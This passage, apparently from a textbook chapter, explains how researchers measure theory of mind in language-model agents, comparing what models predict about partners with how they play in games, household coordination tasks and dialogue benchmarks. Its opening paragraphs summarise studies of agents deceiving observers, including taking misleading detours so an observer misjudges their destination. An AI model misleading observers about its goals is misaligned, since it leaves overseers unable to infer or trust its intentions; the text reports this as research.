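In other recent work, agents also change beliefs by acting. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studies deception through both words and behaviour in simulated physical settings. Its agents are vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the belief is about the agent itself. The agent crosses a grid to one of several possible destinations while an observer tries to infer its destination from its path. The agent earns 100 points for arriving and loses a point for each horizontal or vertical step (slightly more for a diagonal one), so every misleading detour lowers its score.

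Olivia will fall for the same trick every time, because the rules that turn what she sees into what she believes never change. The observer on the grid, however, learns from earlier rounds, so a detour that misled it at first may later give the agent away. The kind of fixed strategy that works on Olivia should then stop working. But an agent could also adapt without any idea of what the observer believes, by trying new detours and keeping those that earn more points.

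## Comparing what an agent predicts with what it then does

An agent that misleads an observer may have worked out what the observer believes, or it may only have repeated detours that had been rewarded. To learn more about how the agent chooses its moves, an experimenter can ask it to predict the other player's move and, separately, to choose its own move in the same situation. The experimenter can then calculate how well the agent would have done if it had acted on its prediction, and compare that with how well it did.

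Psychologists seldom ask people both what someone else will do and what they would do in response. Someone who wants to catch Sally and expects her to look in the basket will presumably wait by it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can't assume this of a language model, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for models are "broken" because they test only prediction. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt well to them functional theory of mind.

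### A partner who always plays rock

Each ability has its own measure. Over T rounds, the literal loss is the distance between what the partner did and what the agent said the partner would do:

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

The partner's actual moves are a₁ to a_T, and the predicted moves are â₁ to â_T. The function φ redescribes the moves at whatever level the experimenter cares about, such as the goals or beliefs behind them, and D is any measure of distance. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of moves the agent predicted wrongly.

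The functional regret is the reward that the agent missed:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have received with the best strategy against that partner. Dividing the sum by T gives the regret per round.

Suppose the partner plays rock every time in rock-paper-scissors, and a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper earns 1 a round. An agent that picks its moves at random earns

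1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0

so its regret is 1 a round. An agent that stubbornly plays scissors has a regret of 2.

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against partners who never changed their move. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of these moves correctly. If the partner plays rock and the agent expects scissors, it will play rock and tie, which costs 1. If it expects paper, it will play scissors and lose, which costs 2. When the two mistakes are equally common, a wrong forecast therefore costs 1.5 on average, and acting on its forecasts would have given Llama-2 a regret of

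0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048

a round, which is the figure that Riemer and colleagues report. Its actual regret was 0.971, about the same as for random play.

Several of the early models played the three moves about equally often. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a strategy no opponent can exploit. Some researchers think artificial agents should aim for such equilibria. Riemer and colleagues accept this for a closed system of well-designed programs, but they point out that an equilibrium player prepares for the worst opponent and so gains nothing from a weak one. Most of the people and programs a language model deals with will not play optimally.

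To predict a partner who has played rock fifty times, a model only has to continue repetitive text, which is what its developers trained it to do. A program that counted the partner's past moves scored 97.4%, slightly above Llama-2's 96.8%. The experiment shows that Llama-2's forecasts had little to do with its own moves, but it provides no evidence that Llama-2 understood anything about the partner's mind.

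### Knowing the next move and still playing badly

The table gives results for rock-paper-scissors against partners who never change their move. The simple learner in the first row records how well each move has scored and starts with high estimates for moves it has not tried. Its forecasts come from the separate count of past moves.

| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
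|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mixtral, reasoning in writing first | 33.5% | 0.998 | 0.648 |
| Mixtral, shown its own forecast | 92.0% | 0.119 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The chat version of Llama-2, which was further trained to follow instructions, predicted worse than the plain version. Riemer and colleagues say this kind of training tends to improve play, but the margins of error for these two models' regrets overlap.

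One remedy is to show the model the forecast before it moves. With Mixtral, another open model of that period, this reduced regret to 0.643, compared with 0.881 when the same question-and-answer format was used without a forecast. A large gap remained, and Mixtral did slightly better when it just continued the record of the game.

Riemer and colleagues also gave the newer Llama-3 70B the partner's actual next move. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the instructions also stressed getting the highest reward. The simple learner did better than either, even though it had to discover the partner's habits and the rules of the game by losing a few rounds. With three worked examples of good reasoning and no information about the next move, Llama-3's regret fell to 0.121.

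If a player knows that its partner is about to play rock, any remaining regret must come from something other than a failure to predict the partner. Similarly, MindGames persuaders still lost when they could see the bot's states. Llama-3 did slightly better without the list of payoffs (0.103) and much worse without the record of earlier rounds. This suggests that it chose moves based on what had won before and had trouble working out the winning move from the payoffs. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to reason over a long record.

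Functional regret therefore combines the effects of misjudging the partner, failing to work out the best reply, and losing track of the game. Telling the agent its partner's next move removes the first problem, so the difference between its regret with and without that information estimates how much the misjudgement contributed. Without this control, high regret shows that the agent played badly but not which of these problems caused it.

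Accuracy can also be misleading when an agent does act on its forecasts. Suppose its partner in rock-paper-scissors plays rock. An agent that expects scissors will play rock and tie, while one that expects paper will play scissors and lose, though both forecasts are equally wrong. An agent with lower accuracy can therefore score higher overall if its mistakes reduce its score less.

### Playing better than the forecasts allow

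The DeepSeek model, in the last row of the table, shows the opposite gap. It is a smaller network trained to imitate the reasoning model R1. It played slightly better than the simple learner but predicted only 63.7% of the moves of a partner who never varied. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been seven times as high.

Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and wonder whether training in reasoning weakens a model's ability to predict. The model may instead never have needed the prediction. A player can notice that paper keeps winning and go on playing it without expecting its partner to play rock, which Ho and colleagues would call a habit. The model may also have responded to the question about its partner with a long and unhelpful search for a hidden pattern. Under any of these explanations, a wrong prediction doesn't show that the agent lacked the information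 it needed to play well.

The good results did not carry over reliably to partners who responded to the model. These partners played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. In rock-paper-scissors the model's regret rose to 0.906, against 0.224 for the simple learner. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, it was 0.045 against 0.468, so here the model did better. In the prisoner's dilemma it was 4.789 against 0.248, even though the model predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves. (The games have different payoffs, so regrets are comparable only within a game.)

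In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can predict its partner correctly and still do badly. Each player earns more in any single round by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Against a partner who copies the player's last move, a betrayal earns more now but leads the partner to betray in the next round. A player who correctly predicts the partner's next move and chooses the best immediate reply will betray every time. To do well, the player has to see that its move today determines what the partner does tomorrow, which is closer to planning than anything needed against a partner whose behavior is fixed.

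Riemer and colleagues tested models that are small or old by current standards, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the same games. More recent work has made the same comparison in richer settings.

### Agents that have to tell one another things

In *EnactToM*, language models control two to four agents in a simulated home. Each agent knows some facts that the others don't, is barred from certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. One might know which cabinet a picture frame belongs on, while another knows where the frame is. A task is solved if every object and door ends up as the goal requires. At the end of each run, the agents also answer questions about one another's knowledge, such as what state one of them thinks the fridge is in.

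In the published headline result, all seven models scored 0% on the hard tasks and averaged 45% on the belief questions. The two figures use different standards, because a model got credit for a task only if it succeeded in all three runs, while the 45% is an average over single runs. The next table uses single runs throughout.

| Model | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: belief questions |
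|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

*Some runs are missing for these models and count as failures.

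On the hard tasks, the models did better at answering belief questions than at solving tasks under both scoring standards. Per run, they solved about 5% of tasks and answered 45% of belief questions correctly. When success was required in all three runs, the figures were 0% and about 16%. The 0% adds little evidence, because with a 5% chance of success per run, three independent runs would all succeed on only one task in 8,000, and the percentages suggest that each set has only 40 tasks.

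There is no general gap on the standard tasks. Five of the seven models solved tasks at least as often as they answered belief questions correctly, and the averages for the two measures are almost equal, at about 19%. The standard and hard sets differ in how the researchers made them. A language model wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and earlier failures made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard one. These were failures to act, so basing new tasks on them will lower the scores for acting, while nothing in the procedure makes the belief questions harder. Belief scores more than doubled from the standard set to the hard one. The hard set is useful for finding out what current models can't do, but the size of its gap partly reflects how the researchers built it.

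An agent could also fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to other minds. To guard against this, the researchers ran every candidate task with all the private facts revealed to everyone and kept only the tasks that agents could then solve. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. They also allowed twice as many turns and messages in the real runs. But agents who already share every fact need hardly any messages, so the check doesn't show that a given model can manage a tight message limit. The researchers say that, for weaker models, they still need to separate physical skill from coordination.

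They examined 40 failures by hand and traced 37 to breakdowns in who told what to whom. In one, an agent that could reach only one teammate used its only successful message on a minor detail and wasted two other attempts on someone it couldn't reach. In another, the only agent who knew the right cabinet worked on other tasks for 15 turns. Its partners guessed, put the picture frame on the wrong cabinet, and had used up their messages by the time that agent spoke.

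That second agent may not have known that its partners would guess, or it may have known and failed to prioritize the message. The belief questions could help show which, but they come at the end of the run. Asking at the moment of choice ("Does your partner know which cabinet?") would reveal more, though it might also prompt the agent to send the message. In another kind of failure in the audit, an agent opens the fridge as required but never tells its teammates. Success depends only on the state of the house, so silence about the fridge can't by itself have made them fail the task.

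### From a state of mind to the next thing said

Other researchers use the word "functional" for a task in which the agent makes no move. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in which one person counsels, comforts or tries to persuade another. In the task they call "literal", a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how far that speaker trusts the other. In the task they call "functional", the model sees a full description of the speaker's state of mind, but not the conversation, and picks which of four continuations fits it.

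Both test literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, since the second also asks the agent to predict what other people will do. The second tests whether the agent can infer behaviour from mental states, which a planner needs to do, but it doesn't require the agent to adapt to anyone.

Most of the 14 models did well on the first task and very badly on the second. GPT-5 scored between 93% and 95% on the first, depending on the kind of conversation, and between 15% and 17% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4.1 scored as low as 6% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 98% to 99% on the first task and 80% to 87% on the second. Google withdrew that version in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the test on it.

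A model that couldn't use the description of the speaker would score about 25%. One that scores 6% consistently picks wrong answers, so its score needs a different explanation. GPT-4o wrote both the descriptions and the wrong continuations, and made the wrong continuations resemble the right one. Some of them may have seemed to follow more naturally from the description than the right one did. The people who checked the items also had much more trouble recognising the right continuation than rejecting the wrong ones, and only 523 of 1,000 items passed.

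Yadav and colleagues answer that experts can do the task. On a sample of 20 items from one of the three kinds of conversation, a professional counsellor got all 20 right, and a co-author with experience of such conversations got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that the answers to those items can be worked out, but the sample is small and leaves out the other two kinds of conversation.

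GPT-5's score on the counselling items rose to 95% when the wrong answers were replaced with passages from unrelated conversations, which shows it could match a description to a topic. Restoring the whole conversation raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 100 items from 28% to 65% but left GPT-5's at about 23%. Missing context therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's failure, though a preference for misleading options still might.

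One experiment tested whether Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the answers by changing the descriptions so that no continuation fitted and adding "none of the above" as an option. Gemini chose that option on 80% to 95% of items. Mistral 24B, which had scored below 8% on the ordinary items, chose it on 97% to 99%. A model that rejected every continuation would also score well, so the experiment also needs items where "none of the above" is available but wrong.

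Yadav and colleagues removed references to the answer letters from Gemini's written reasoning and gave the rest to Mistral 24B. Mistral's score on the counselling items rose from 6% to 60%, compared with 7% when it was given GPT-5's reasoning. Gemini's reasoning evidently helped, but it still eliminated the options one by one, so it may have revealed which option was left without helping Mistral work out the answer.

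An earlier benchmark, SimpleToM, first released in 2024, found a similar gap using invented stories. It tests whether models can identify what a character knows and predict how the character will behave. For example, a shopper might take a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. A model may correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will complain. According to Yadav and colleagues, leading models tested on SimpleToM tracked mental states but didn't use them to predict behaviour. Like their second task, SimpleToM compares two kinds of prediction.

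### Removing the forecast from the agent

An agent's moves may not match its forecasts because it produces the two separately. Hypothetical Minds, an agent that Cross and colleagues built in 2024, connects them by forming hypotheses about the other players' strategies, checking these against what those players do, and using them to plan its own moves. Because the hypotheses are a distinct part of the program, an experimenter can remove that part and see how the agent's behavior changes.

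If the agent plays worse without its hypotheses about other players, it was relying on them in that game. This doesn't show that the game requires every agent to form such hypotheses, because the simple learner wins at rock-paper-scissors without them. If the agent plays just as well without its hypotheses, the game can't be a good test of theory of mind, because an agent can succeed at it without using theory of mind.

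Removing a part also leaves the agent with less text to work from and less reasoning before each move, and either could harm its play. A fairer comparison would leave the part in place and feed it hypotheses about a different player. If the agent plays no better with a wrong hypothesis than with none, the content of the hypothesis matters, not just the extra reasoning. A further comparison would feed it the other player's true strategy, for the same reason that Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 the next move.

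### What the ability is

Riemer and colleagues want to define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves, so they do not think an agent needs an explicit model of other minds to have it. They argue that requiring a model would make sense only if agents with models could behave in ways that agents without them could not. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, methods with and without models can express exactly the same policies, which are rules for choosing what to do after each possible history.

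A program that looked up the planner's action for each history in a list would behave exactly as the planner does. This is a serious objection to inferring how an agent works from its behaviour. But the argument concerns what a policy can express, and leaves open how an agent comes to have that policy. Ho and colleagues' case for a causal model depends on how the agent comes to have it, because a list has no entry for a new situation.

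The two definitions also give different results for some agents. The simple learner has excellent functional theory of mind when its partner always plays rock, but it has no planning theory of mind. It doesn't represent beliefs, and changing this partner's beliefs wouldn't change what the partner plays. Conversely, an agent might understand well how its partner's beliefs lead to actions and still have high regret because it is bad at adding up payoffs.

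A test that defines the ability by performance shows how well the agent does with the partners in the test, and the result applies to other partners only as far as they resemble those. Someone deciding whether to let a model negotiate for them needs to know this, but doesn't need a theory of how the model works. Defining the ability as having a causal model would support a broader conclusion, because an agent with such a model should also cope when beliefs, desires or circumstances combine in new ways, but no single score can establish that an agent has one.

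Trying an agent on new partners would seem to be the natural way to settle the matter, and Riemer and colleagues offer a measure of how much a task demands of this kind. The experimenter draws two partners at random, works out the best strategy against one, and calculates its regret against the other. In rock-paper-scissors with partners who each repeat one move, the two partners are the same a third of the time, which costs nothing. Otherwise the strategy ties or loses, at an average cost of 1.5:

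1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 1

The result is as bad as random play, so an agent that treats all partners alike can't succeed. In a game where the same strategy is best with every partner, the measure would be 0, and a high score in that game wouldn't show that an agent can adapt.

The simple learner also adapts to new partners. Against a partner who always plays scissors, it loses a few rounds and then settles on rock. Adapting to new partners therefore rules out a fixed routine but not trial and error.

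A change of goal is more revealing. Suppose that after the partner has played rock for fifty rounds, the experimenter announces that the loser of each round now gets the point. A player who expects rock will switch to scissors at once, while one who has only learned that paper wins will keep playing paper until it has lost several points. The next move therefore distinguishes the two. The experimenter can make the problem harder by also changing what the partner believes in the same round, so that the right move depends on a goal and a belief that have never occurred together. *DialToM* and *EnactToM* vary the people and the tasks a good deal, but neither changes an agent's goal halfway through to test whether it can use what it knows in a new way.

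Success would still leave some doubt about a model trained on a vast amount of text, since that text may include many games with reversed rules. How much doubt depends on what the training covered. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a network trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers forced it to take valid but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible streets. A network trained on random games of Othello passed the equivalent tests, but one trained on championship games failed them. Random play reaches positions that experts avoid, and learning the board helps a network predict what happens in them. Stories and conversations may resemble the taxi rides, since people mostly write about what people ordinarily do.

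Generalisation can't show which definition is right, because each serves a different purpose, but it can make one explanation of a particular agent's success much more likely than another. An agent that handles a hundred combinations of partner, belief and goal after training on only a few of them probably has something that works like a causal model, even if nobody can find it.

Researchers can also look directly for a representation of belief inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small models false-belief stories. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to identify separately what the character believed and what was actually true. Altering that activity changed the models' answers, including on tasks the researchers had not used to find it. These models therefore had some representation of belief that affected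 their *answers*.

The textbook gives three reasons why such a model might still act badly. It may lack the ability after all, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or its representations of belief may not affect which action it chooses. Prompts that make a model think about the other player sometimes help, which favours the second explanation. The experiments with Llama-3 suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because that model kept making avoidable mistakes even when it was given the partner's next move.

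No known study has yet altered a model's representation of another player's belief during a game. Suppose an agent in the simulated home still has a message to send, and researchers change its representation of its partner's belief so that the partner already knows the right cabinet. If the agent now answers that the partner knows and also saves the message for something else, the same representation guides both its answer and its action. If only the answer changes, its predictions and actions depend on different representations.
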